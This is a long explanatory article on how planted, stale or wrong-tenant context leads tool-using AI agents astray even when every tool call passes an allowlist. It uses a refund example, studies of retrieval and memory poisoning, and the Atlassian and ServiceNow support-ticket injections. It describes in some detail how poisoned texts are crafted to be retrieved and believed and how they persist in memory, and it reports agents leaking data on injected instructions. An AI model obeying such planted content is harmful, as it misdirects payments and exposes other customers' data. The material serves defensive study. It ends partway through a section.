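# How poisoned, outdated and wrong-tenant context misleads AI agents that use only permitted tools

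## What does a tool allowlist check, and what does it miss?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results until it has finished a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database query, a payment function or an email service. Since a tool call can move money or delete files, companies that deploy agents usually restrict which tools an agent can use. The simplest restriction is a tool allowlist, which names the tools the agent may call. The software that runs the agent refuses calls to any other tool.

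An allowlist does not check what an agent has read before it calls a tool, although agents choose their actions based on what they have read. If a document contains the wrong bank account number, an agent that reads it can send money to that account with a payment tool it is allowed to use. An attacker may have planted the number, or the document may be old or concern a different customer.

### One turn of the loop

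For example, a software company might have a billing agent whose allowlist contains four tools, which let it search documents, read customer accounts, issue refunds and send email. The company serves many business customers, called tenants, from one shared system and must keep each tenant's data separate. A user at one tenant, Acme, asks the agent for a $400 refund on an invoice that Acme paid twice.

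Before the model produces anything, the surrounding software assembles a context, which is everything the model reads before its next step. The context starts with the company's instructions, descriptions of the four tools and the user's request. If the agent has persistent memory (state saved in one session and read in later ones), the software may add what the agent stored about Acme last spring. The model then proposes a call, probably a search for the invoice. The search uses retrieval, which finds the best matches in a store of documents or records and adds them to the context, so the context now includes the invoice's text. On the next turn, the model proposes fetching Acme's account record, which is also added. It then proposes the refund, with a payee and an amount, and finally an email to confirm it.

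Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, put the loop into a compact notation. At step t the model receives a context hₜ, which contains the user's request and all earlier calls and results. It produces a set of proposed calls Cₜ. Each call pairs a tool τ with its arguments x, the values that fill in the details, such as payee and amount. A controller outside the model lets a subset Eₜ of those calls run. Their results Oₜ go onto the end of the context:

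hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ∥ (Eₜ, Oₜ)

where ∥ stands for appending. The loop ends when the model answers without proposing another call. An attacker who can write into something the agent will read only has to change Oₜ. The user's request, the model and the controller can all stay exactly as they were.

The appending step puts material of very different standing side by side. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to outside data and tools, found that many implementations keep context, metadata and executable instructions together without strong isolation. By the time the model fills in the payee of a refund, it may have seen one account number in Acme's record, another in a memory entry and a third in an attached PDF. The resulting call contains a tool name and some values, so unless other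 software has tracked where the number came from, nobody can tell from the call which of the three sources supplied it.

### Four checks on a proposed call

The controller could check a proposed call in four ways. A *name check* looks up whether the tool is on the list, so it allows the refund tool but not a tool for deleting accounts. A *form check* compares the arguments with the tool's schema, which defines the arguments the tool takes and their types, so it stops a refund whose amount is a word instead of a number. A *value check* tests the particular values, such as by comparing the payee with a list of verified accounts and the amount with a ceiling. An *authorization check* determines whether the effect of the whole call is allowed, which here means whether this refund may happen for this user and this purpose. A $400 payment to a verified account can still be wrong if the invoice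 belongs to somebody else.

A plain allowlist checks only the tool's name. In the notation above, a call (τ, x) runs whenever τ is on the list, regardless of the arguments x or the context hₜ. Li and colleagues give the example of a tool for sending money. Once the tool is on the list, the model can supply any recipient.

Software for building agents often also checks the format of a tool call's arguments, which makes the gap left by a tool allowlist look smaller than it is. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) points out that a schema can reject a malformed account number but not a well-formed one that belongs to an attacker. He read the public source code of three toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, to see whether anything checks the concrete values in a proposed call before it takes effect and refuses by default. All three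 limited which tools the agent could reach, but none made that check by default. In LlamaIndex's multi-agent workflow, for example, the code checks that the chosen tool exists and then runs it with whatever arguments the model supplied. He also built a small demonstration in LangChain with a simulated merchant. A fixed model output contained a request to change the payout account to an attacker's, and the normal dispatch code applied the change.

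One independent researcher did this audit. He examined particular versions of the toolkits and tested no live service. The toolkits leave the decision to developers, who can add the missing check, and he doesn't present the gap as a bug. The finding matters mostly for teams that assume a tool allowlist already closes the gap.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and the services that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer. Those services can identify an agent and restrict the categories of tool it may invoke. However, the agent's credential does not record which user's task justifies a given call, and the service that handles the call receives the agent's identity but not the limits of the user's request.

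In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction, between syntactic validity and semantic authorization. A call is syntactically valid when it fits the tool's interface. It is semantically authorized when the requested operation and the information in it are permissible for the task, purpose and destination. They note that ordinary tool permissions determine whether an agent may invoke a tool, but not which values from the context it may use in each argument.

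*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls a tool argument authority-bearing if changing it can change whom or what the call reaches. Examples are the recipient of an email, the path of a file and the participants in a meeting. The subject line and body of an email are classed as content. On the paper's synthetic benchmark of 200 attacks, a tool allowlist let all 200 through, and so did a slightly stricter check that the requested action matched the tool. This result follows from the benchmark's design, since every attack corrupts an argument of a permitted tool. The benchmark doesn't measure how common such attacks are, but it does show that checking the tool's name does nothing to stop them.

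Several recent designs add checks that a tool allowlist lacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) can let an agent fetch web pages but block a particular address. *AgentCap* (2026) rejects a payee whose only source is an untrusted document. *Agenra* (2026) checks each effect against the user's permissions and a separate limit for the application.

### One refund, four ways to go wrong

In a correct run of the Acme case, the agent finds Acme's invoice, reads Acme's account record, pays $400 to the bank account on that record and emails the user a short confirmation. The four versions below use the same tools in the same order, and every call passes the allowlist.

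**A planted note changes the payee.** Someone outside the company has sent in a document that the search tool can find, containing a note that Acme's refunds now go to a new account. The agent retrieves the note with the invoice, treats it as a correction to the account record, and pays $400 to a stranger.

**The agent's memory holds the number of a closed bank account.** Months ago, the agent processed another refund for Acme and saved the account number to avoid looking it up again. The number was correct then, but Acme has since changed banks, so the agent sends the new refund to the old account. No attacker is involved, and the bank may return the money.

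**Search returns Birch's invoice.** Birch is another tenant, with an invoice for the same product and amount. The search tool doesn't filter by customer and ranks Birch's invoice first. The agent takes the invoice number and payee from it, so Birch receives a refund it never requested. The confirmation email then gives Acme's user the details of Birch's invoice.

**The email includes internal notes.** The refund is correct, but the account record also contains remarks by the sales team, perhaps that Acme is likely to leave and that staff may offer a discount of up to 20%. To make the confirmation helpful and complete, the agent includes those remarks. The company had good reason to let the agent both read that record and write to Acme.

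| Version | Name check | Form check | Value check | Authorization check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note | Passes | Passes | Fails if the payee must match Acme's account record | Fails |
| Closed account | Passes | Passes | Passes against a list of payees from the time of the first refund; fails against the current record | Fails if it uses the current record |
| Birch's invoice | Passes | Passes | Passes if any real invoice and any verified customer account will do | Fails if it compares the owner of the invoice with the user's company |
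| Internal notes | Passes | Passes | Passes, since payee, amount and email address are all correct | Fails if it covers the text of the email |

The conditions in the table are hard to meet. A value check needs a list to compare the value with, and that list can go out of date just as the agent's memory did. An authorization check needs facts that a list of tools doesn't contain: who is asking, who owns a record, who may see a remark, and when somebody last confirmed an account number. Trust labels keep those facts attached to retrieved text and stored state.

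Ameur and colleagues give a reason to treat the other three cases as security problems, like the planted note, rather than as software quality problems. They call a value "trusted-but-unauthorized" when it comes from a trusted source but the user never asked for it. In their example, a user asks the agent to send a summary to "my manager" and the agent picks the legal team's address out of the company directory. Outdated directories and old email threads can produce such values without any attacker, and the effect on the person at the other end is the same as in an attack.

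### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave part of this problem its name in computer security. It tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on its own use to a file in its home directory, so the staff had given it a license to write any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a license to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

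Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame, because the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody else granted the compiler its license. Telling the compiler to avoid the billing file by name would protect only that file. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters" because it held authority from both the user who ran it and its own license, and had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular write. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone induces to use that authority on their behalf.

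Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Tymshare had first tried a smaller fix, a system call that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs needed more than two. By then the rules for opening a file had also grown complicated, taking fourteen logical operators the last time Hardy wrote them out.

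The planted note in the Acme case closely matches this story. The billing agent is authorized to make payments for the company and acts on customers' requests. The false account number corresponds to the file name, and the allowlist corresponds to the operating system, which checked the program's license but could not check whose purpose the write served.

Surapani and colleagues consider the confused deputy the clearest way to understand authorization failures in agents, but they list three differences from the original. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the text it reads. Its authority is spread over users, operators, sub-agents and services. The hostile request also arrives inside an email or a document, whereas the compiler received it as an explicit parameter. That last difference makes Hardy's remedy harder to apply to agents. The compiler's code already had separate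 routes for a file name built into the program and one that the user typed in, but an agent has only one context. Somebody would have to turn "refund Acme" into a reference to Acme's account before the model reads anything untrusted, and keep the model from replacing that reference later. In the literature they reviewed, Surapani and colleagues found no framework that enforces capabilities end to end in this way, and no work on combining capabilities with tasks stated in ordinary language.

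The confused-deputy comparison is weaker for the other three versions. With the closed account and Birch's invoice, the agent acts on a wrong fact but doesn't misuse its authority on anyone's behalf. The comparison fits the internal notes least. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined freedom from confused-deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which is roughly the property that untrusted input cannot influence protected outcomes. The planted note violates that property, but leaking the internal notes is a failure of confidentiality, because trusted information reaches the wrong reader. Even a complete cure for confused deputies would therefore probably not prevent the leak.

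### What an allowlist does achieve

Allowlists are still useful. If the billing agent has no tool for deleting records, no planted note can make it delete them. This holds whatever the model does, unlike an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow. If a second agent only answers questions about invoices, leaving the refund tool off its list rules out the first three wrong payments. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the tools that its current task needs.

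Li and colleagues tested a tool filter, which limits an agent to the tools relevant to its task. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary office and banking tasks with planted attacks. With the model Qwen3-max, the filter reduced the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that reach their goal) from 21.2% to 1.5%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when no attack was present, from 66.3% to 48.3%, probably because agents often discover halfway through a task that they need a tool nobody foresaw.

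The 1.5% also partly reflects the mix of attacks. Of the 609 combinations of task and attack in Li and colleagues' AgentDojo set, 524 required the agent to use a different tool from the one the task needed, and only 85 kept the tool and changed an argument. When they separated the two kinds, the filter worked much better against attacks that switched tools. On AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks unfold over many steps, 40.4% of attacks still succeeded with the filter, down from 76.3%.

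In another experiment, they tested the name check alone on 285 proposed calls that they had labeled unauthorized, some from a model under attack and some constructed for the test. It stopped 31 and admitted the other 254, or 89%. That figure depends heavily on which calls went into the set, since 226 of the 285 were stopped only by checks on the stage of the task or on how many times the agent had already used a permission. A repeated refund, for example, requires the check on prior use, because the second payment looks exactly like the first and both name a tool on the list.

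An allowlist also limits damage less when its entries are broad. A tool that reads one customer's invoices restricts an agent far more than one that runs any database query, though each is a single entry on the list. Combinations of tools matter too, because an agent that can both read private records and send email can leak those records. Surapani and colleagues warn that permissions and tools may also change without a code release. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments, or a tool's operator may change its description. They recommend a fresh approval whenever that happens.

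## How can planted text in a retrieved document redirect a permitted tool call?

The planted note could redirect Acme's $400 to a stranger only if the search returned the note along with the invoice and the model used the note's account number instead of the one on Acme's record. Context poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in a source that an agent will later read. It can cause harm within a single session, even if the agent saves nothing to memory. Poisoned text that the agent does save can cause harm again later.

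Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called the two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the use of retrieval to answer questions. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, and succeeds if the system gives that answer. In their running example, the attacker gets a chatbot to name Tim Cook as the CEO of OpenAI.

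### Why a few texts can be enough

Searches of this kind usually compare meanings, not exact words. A model called an encoder turns each stored text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. The question goes through an encoder too, and the search gives each stored text T a score against the question Q:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

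Here f_Q and f_T encode questions and texts, respectively, and Sim measures how close two embeddings are, for example by the angle between them. The k highest-scoring texts go into the context. In the experiments below, k is usually five or ten.

The attacker needs only one of those k places, and a planted text takes one if it outscores the kth-best genuine text. Nearly everything in a large collection is about something else and scores far lower, so adding a million articles on botany to the billing agent's document store would do almost nothing to keep out a planted note about Acme's refunds.

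Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia, with k also set to five. Each planted text had two parts. One part resembled the question, so that the search would rank the text highly. In the simplest version it was the question itself, which meant the attacker needed no access to the search system. The other part was a short passage, written by a language model, that stated the wrong answer as fact. They also tested partial versions and a version with an instruction, using Google's PaLM 2 model and 100 questions:

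| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the wrong answer to that question | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

When the planted text contained only the question, the search always returned it, but it gave the model nothing false to repeat. The false passage was persuasive by itself, but the search often returned genuine texts instead. With both parts present, GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer as often as PaLM 2 did. Using a larger collection of 21 million Wikipedia texts barely reduced the success rate, which was 95%.

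Changing the search method can make planted documents harder to retrieve, but it doesn't always keep them out. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested 50 attacks on 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site about security. Each attack used a pair of documents tuned by an algorithm to sit close to the target question. A search by embeddings alone returned both documents in 38% of attacks, while a hybrid search that also scored matching keywords never returned both. When Thornton tuned the documents for both kinds of score, between 20% and 44% of attacks succeeded. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, the hybrid search returned both documents in all 25 attacks, although they also appeared for harmless questions, which would make them easier to notice.

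### What newer tests change

The PoisonedRAG set-up favours the attacker. It plants five texts per question and the search returns five, so the model receives almost no genuine evidence. Zou and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often when the search returned more texts than they had planted. Korn (2026) criticises the set-up on these grounds in *Architecture Matters* and tests a case that is harder for the attacker, with one planted text per question and a search that returns ten. The test used GPT-5-mini and 921 questions.

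Korn's planted texts followed a method from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which allows the attacker only one text per question. Besides contradicting the right answer, the text acknowledges that many sources give that answer and describes them as outdated. A plain RAG system, which searches once and then answers, gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions that it had answered correctly without an attack. An agent that could search again and open individual documents did so for 43.8%. A system that wrote code to inspect about 2,600 related passages did best, at 24.4%, though Korn can't tell whether it compared the passages more carefully or whether one false passage has less influence among thousands.

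Korn also planted the same wrong answers in ordinary passages that said nothing about outdated sources. When the search returned one of these, it misled the agent only 14.9% of the time, so the more elaborate texts were about three times as effective. For three of the four systems he tested, Korn attributes most of the difference to the wording. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses similar documents, which say that the old answer was once accepted, describe made-up events that overturned it, and attribute the new answer to supposed authorities.

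The note in the Acme case has the same structure. It is worded more as a replacement for the account record than as a challenge to it. Companies do change banks, and an agent that ignored every such correction would keep paying closed accounts.

Korn's results for agents may be too optimistic for business use. His questions are about facts on Wikipedia, where other passages can support the right answer and the model may already know it from training. No model has learned Acme's account number in training, and the billing agent may find only one genuine record that contradicts the planted note.

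The measured success rate also depends on how researchers count successes. Zou and colleagues counted any response that contained the attacker's answer, and found that a manual check gave similar totals. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compares two ways of counting on a small Llama model with one planted passage per question. Of 100 responses, 60 contained the attacker's answer, but this count can include responses that mention the answer only to reject it. Another model judged that 35 responses endorsed the answer and that nine more were unclear.

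### Planted instructions and planted facts

An indirect prompt injection is context poisoning in which the planted text is an instruction to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They showed that an outsider could plant instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository for someone else's model to retrieve. Earlier work on malicious prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chat. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on applications they built for the purpose. In one case, instructions invisible to the person viewing a web page still influenced the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because the text could control whether and how an application called other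 software.

Planted text can redirect a tool call by stating a false fact, without including any instructions. *Attacks by Content* (2025), a position paper, uses its title phrase for attacks that subvert an agent through false data, and argues that defenses against injected instructions are not sufficient to stop them. The note about Acme could instruct the agent to disregard the account record and pay a particular account, or it could state only that Acme changed banks in March. The false fact can be enough because the user has already asked for a refund and the agent needs only a payee.

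A filter that looks for commands may detect the instruction by its wording, such as a phrase that tells the model to override its earlier directions. The false sentence about the new bank is worded just as a true one would be, so the filter could catch it only by checking the account number against a more trustworthy source.

In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested their filter, which combines rules for suspicious phrases with checks for contradictions and for documents that don't resemble their neighbors. It caught every document with a planted instruction, 53% of those with an added contradiction, 20% of those with subtly altered claims, and none of those with a swapped name or number. Each test contained only about 15 poisoned samples, so the true detection rate for swaps could be as high as 20%. The tests measured only whether the filter detected a poisoned document,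 not whether the document would have misled the model.

Other signals fail for related reasons. Zou and colleagues tried to detect planted passages by how unnaturally they read, but a language model had written them, and they read as smoothly as genuine ones. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. It stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks when the context contained one planted passage and none when it contained five, probably because too little genuine text was left for comparison.

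Detectors for planted instructions also do worse on agents than their published results suggest. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-tested released detectors on tool outputs from the AgentDojo benchmark. At their default settings, the detectors caught many injections but raised false alarms on a fifth of the harmless outputs. One detector, PIGuard, flagged a tool's message that a password had changed. When the threshold was set to keep false alarms at 1%, the detectors missed almost every injection. Detectors built for agents caught most injections in AgentDojo but missed most of those in an older test based on emails and tables.

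Blocking every instruction in retrieved text would also stop agents from completing some legitimate tasks. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and tells the agent to enter it on a confirmation page. The agent has to follow this outside instruction to finish the job.

### What changes in the agent's calls

Planted text may lead an agent to call a tool that the task didn't require. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a user wants a summary of a Slack conversation, and one message contains an instruction to find a private document in a cloud drive and send it to an outside address. Planted text can also add an extra call to a tool that the task does require. In an example from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a quarterly report and send it to Alice, and the search result contains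 an instruction to send another copy to a stranger. All these tools can be on the allowlist, but the log will show an action that nobody requested, which someone who knows the original request could spot.

A changed argument, like the payee in the Acme case, is harder to see. In Li and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, but a message from another source supplies a different account. Software can catch this if it has a record that the recipient should come from the bill, which is the idea behind argument-level authorization.

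In other attacks, the planted text changes the agent's decision, but the call looks routine. Suppose someone at Acme uploads a forged receipt for a second payment that never took place. The billing agent reads it, concludes that Acme paid twice, and refunds $400 to Acme's verified account. The tool, payee and amount all match the request, and the user is entitled to ask for refunds, but the agent's reason for paying is wrong.

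Zou and colleagues tested this kind of attack on an agent built with ReAct, a framework in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The agent could only search for documents and submit an answer. Planted texts led it to the attacker's answer on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in three datasets. The agent used the same two tools when it wasn't under attack, so a list of the tools it had called would not have shown that anything was wrong.

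Those rates are well below the 91% to 99% that the same attack achieved against plain RAG with PaLM 2, which fits Korn's finding that agents resist planted facts better than plain RAG does. *KidnapRAG* (2026) also reports that repeated searching weakens older poisoning attacks. But it adds that planted documents can steer an agent's reasoning from one search to the next, and that several services display some of the agent's reasoning steps and search queries.

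Controls on tool calls often don't intervene in decisions that look routine. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes such a control and explicitly excludes cases where an agent only relies on retrieved facts, because normal tasks also rely on them.

### The Atlassian support ticket

*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), published by the security company Cato Networks in June 2025, demonstrated an attack that started with an ordinary support ticket. The attack used Jira Service Management, Atlassian software that lets people outside a company submit requests to its staff. A month earlier, Atlassian had released a server that gives AI models access to its products through the Model Context Protocol.

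The researchers, acting as an outsider, submitted a ticket containing instructions for an AI model. A support engineer then processed the ticket with Claude Sonnet, which was connected to Atlassian's server. The model followed the instructions using the engineer's permissions. It fetched internal data that the outsider had no right to see and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. The outsider never connected to Atlassian's server. Support engineers normally read internal records and reply to tickets, so an allowlist designed for their job would probably include tools for both.

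This was a proof of concept. Waizel and colleagues report no real attack that used the technique and give no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the model followed the instructions in the ticket. They found many companies' support portals with a Google search, which shows that outsiders can reach the portals, but not that an AI model with access to internal data reads the tickets. Their second scenario, in which an attacker takes over a partner's email account and eventually installs malware on an employee's computer, is hypothetical. Cato sells a product for controlling AI tool calls, and the post recommends it.

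Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the server combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. He considers any server with all three insecure by design, and suggested that a person confirm any reply an attacker could see before the AI posts it. At the time, he couldn't tell whether Atlassian had issued a fix. In an undated note to customers, Atlassian lists prompt injection among the risks of connecting AI models to its products. It recommends giving the AI as little access as possible and having people approve any action that changes data.

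AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports a test that found a weakness similar to Atlassian's in ServiceNow, another platform for handling business requests. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, put an instruction in a ticket, and the agent that read it passed the request to other agents that could read customer records and send email. Those agents worked with the permissions of whoever had triggered them, often an administrator. ServiceNow told Costello that the system was operating "as designed," but it updated its documentation and warned customers about the risk.

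### How often injections succeed on frontier models

Demonstrations like these can't show how often an attack would work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. The 41 scenarios involved calling tools, writing code and operating a computer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. Several authors work for frontier model developers, and others work for the British and American government institutes that test AI.

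There is some evidence that newer models resist injections much better. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the more recent of those two models, succeeded about one-seventeenth as often as attacks on the other. Two models from different companies don't establish a trend, but the gap shows that the choice of model matters a great deal.

Whether 0.5% is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

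1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 independent attempts and 92% after 500. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and can reuse a text that has worked. The competitors were trying hard to find weaknesses, so a casual attacker would probably succeed less often. Still, a company that lets strangers submit support tickets can't assume that an attacker will stop after one attempt.

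The competition's figures were published in March 2026 and don't cover later rounds. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its organizer, Gray Swan, held rounds through August 2026, and a separate three-week contest offers large prizes for injections against agents as companies deploy them.

A model that is good at ignoring planted instructions may still rely on planted facts. Developers can train a model not to follow instructions in a document, but retrieval would be useless if the model also ignored the document's facts. Korn's 43.8% success rate against an agent running on GPT-5-mini is far higher than any in the competition, but the results aren't directly comparable because Korn planted false answers to factual questions, whereas the competitors had to get agents to take harmful actions.

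Thornton gave five models a context containing five harmless documents and two planted ones with dangerous security advice, such as switching off authentication checks. Because the planted documents were already in the context, this part of the study tested only the generation condition. GPT-5.3 reproduced the dangerous advice in 7 of 15 scenarios and Llama 4 in 14. Thornton scored these responses by matching patterns and words, which could also count responses that quoted the advice to warn against it. When another model judged the responses for safety, it found violations in 1 of 15 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 of 15 from Llama 4.

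## How does poisoned content persist in an agent's memory?

The billing agent's context disappears when the session in which it paid Acme's $400 to a stranger ends. After that, the planted note can do further harm only if another search returns it. But if the agent saved the new account number to its persistent memory, the attacker doesn't need to act again. The agent can retrieve the number months later, even after someone has deleted the note, and will then treat it as an established fact about Acme.

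### From an email to a later payment

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide an agent's long-term memory into three parts. The store S holds the entries. A write function W turns the agent's context into changes to the store, and a retrieval function R takes a query and returns some of the entries. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, use similar parts to describe an attack that spans two sessions. If U is what the agent reads in the first session and U′ is the user's input in a later one, then

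S′ = S ∪ W(U, S)

y = G(U′, R(U′, S′))

where S′ is the updated store, G is the language model and y is its response. The attacker controls only part of U, such as an email or a web page, and can't see or edit the store.

Suppose a stranger sends an email saying that Acme's refunds now go to a new account. The billing agent reads it while handling another question, and W shortens it to one line with Acme's name and the account number, which may no longer show who sent the email. When a user at Acme asks for a refund in a later session, R returns the line because it matches the request, and the model uses the number as the payee. Anyone who examined the later session would find only a legitimate request and the agent's own notes. According to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

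The agent has to save the false entry, recall it at the right time and act on it, so the chance of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(recalled, if stored) × P(acted on, if recalled)

Researchers use "attack success rate" for different parts of this product, so a rate of 95% may mean only that the agent saved something.

### What earlier attacks assumed

AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's database. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *MemPoison* that attackers can usually reach an agent only by talking to it. In MINJA, an attack published in 2025, the attacker only sends the agent ordinary queries, and the agent saves malicious records from them. However, Wang and colleagues note that MINJA needs a separate poisoned text for each question it targets.

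A query-only attack also requires access to the agent as a user, and it harms other people only if they share the agent's memory. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) consider such an attack impractical against a personal assistant because the attacker would need the victim's login. The assumption of shared access is more reasonable for workplace agents. Wang and colleagues give the example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for Slack that serves everyone in a channel and builds a memory for the whole channel.

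Both attacks also rely on the agent storing text more or less as it arrives. Many newer memory systems have a model extract the important facts and rewrite them, which can discard the malicious part. Wang and colleagues designed an attack to survive this step by tying the malicious content to something that resembles a proper name, since models tend to copy names unchanged when they rewrite text. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of tests.

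### Four ways for content to enter memory

Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who has no login, can't read the agent's memory and can only place text where the agent will find it. They identify four write channels through which this text can reach the memory, and nine weaknesses that leave the channels open. Two of the weaknesses affect the first three channels below: text from every source sits in one shared context, and no software checks what the model decides to save before it is stored.

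Poisoned content can enter an agent's memory through an explicit instruction. When a user tells an agent to remember something, the agent saves it as stated. Models don't reliably distinguish instructions from data, so a sentence on a web page can have the same effect. In one of Dash and colleagues' examples, a page contains an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication.

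**A standing save policy.** The developer's instructions may tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important. Dash and colleagues found such wording in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Such a policy is too vague to exclude much. The model also loses track of which source a statement came from, so it may give a stranger's claim the same weight as the user's. The planted text doesn't need to mention memory. A false statement about company procedure is enough if it looks useful for later.

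When a session grows too long for the context, the software has the model condense it into a summary, which may go into long-term memory. During this step, called **compaction**, the model has the same trouble telling sources apart, and the summary prompt usually doesn't ask it to separate trusted from untrusted material. An attacker can also make compaction happen sooner with a long document that helps fill the context. If a document repeats a claim several times in different words, the model may treat the claim as important and keep it.

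After completing an unfamiliar task, some agents save the steps as a reusable procedure, often called a skill. No software inspects the skill before the agent saves it, so a step that an attacker slipped into the task becomes part of the skill. Agents that revise their own skills can make this worse, because they treat every step that ran without an error as validated, and later steps may come to depend on the malicious one. A poisoned skill is especially dangerous because the agent follows it directly, whereas it might weigh a poisoned fact against other evidence.

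Srivastava and He (2025) describe a related attack, MemoryGraft, which plants made-up records of past successes. When an agent looks up how it handled a similar task, it finds the false record and may copy the method. Dash and colleagues place this kind of attack under the standing save policy, because the agent saves a record somebody else wrote rather than deriving the procedure from its own work.

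### How design affects the risk

To compare the channels, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples. They tested OpenClaw and HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research that can create its own skills. Both agents ran on the model GPT-OSS-120B with their default settings.

MPBench's attack success rate covers only the first step, storage. After each session, another model checks whether the store contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The average was 50.46% across the two agents. The second metric, the retrieval success rate (RSR), covers a follow-up session on a related subject:

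RSR = stored attacks that influenced the later response ÷ all stored attacks

Despite its name, RSR combines recall and action, since an entry that the agent recalled but ignored doesn't count. It averaged 41.05%.

| Attack | Write channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: RSR | HERMES: stored | HERMES: RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save | Explicit instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
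| Command that waits for the user to say "yes" | Explicit instruction | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact | Save policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of past success | Save policy | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Malicious step in a skill | Experience to procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

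Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attacks that were both stored and influential. That share is about 71% on HERMES and 9% on OpenClaw for the command that waits for a "yes," and about 0.5% on OpenClaw for false facts.

Because the model was the same, the gap must come mainly from the software around it. HERMES saves more readily and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the context at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is present whether or not it is relevant. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model searches it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent on long tasks also make it easier to poison.

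The exact percentages may not carry over to other models. For email, Slack and web pages, the benchmark also put the planted text in a labeled block and told the agent the block was untrusted, a warning that a deployed agent may not get.

### Storage, recall and action in the sleeper-memory study

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the three steps separately, using six commercial and open-weight models. They call their attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false entry stays unused until a relevant conversation. The attack uses one reusable template, which two models refined by repeatedly proposing versions and criticizing the failures. The researchers combined it with 700 pairs of documents and false memories, 500 about the assistant's behavior in conversation, such as a made-up preference, and 200 about actions, such as where to upload files.

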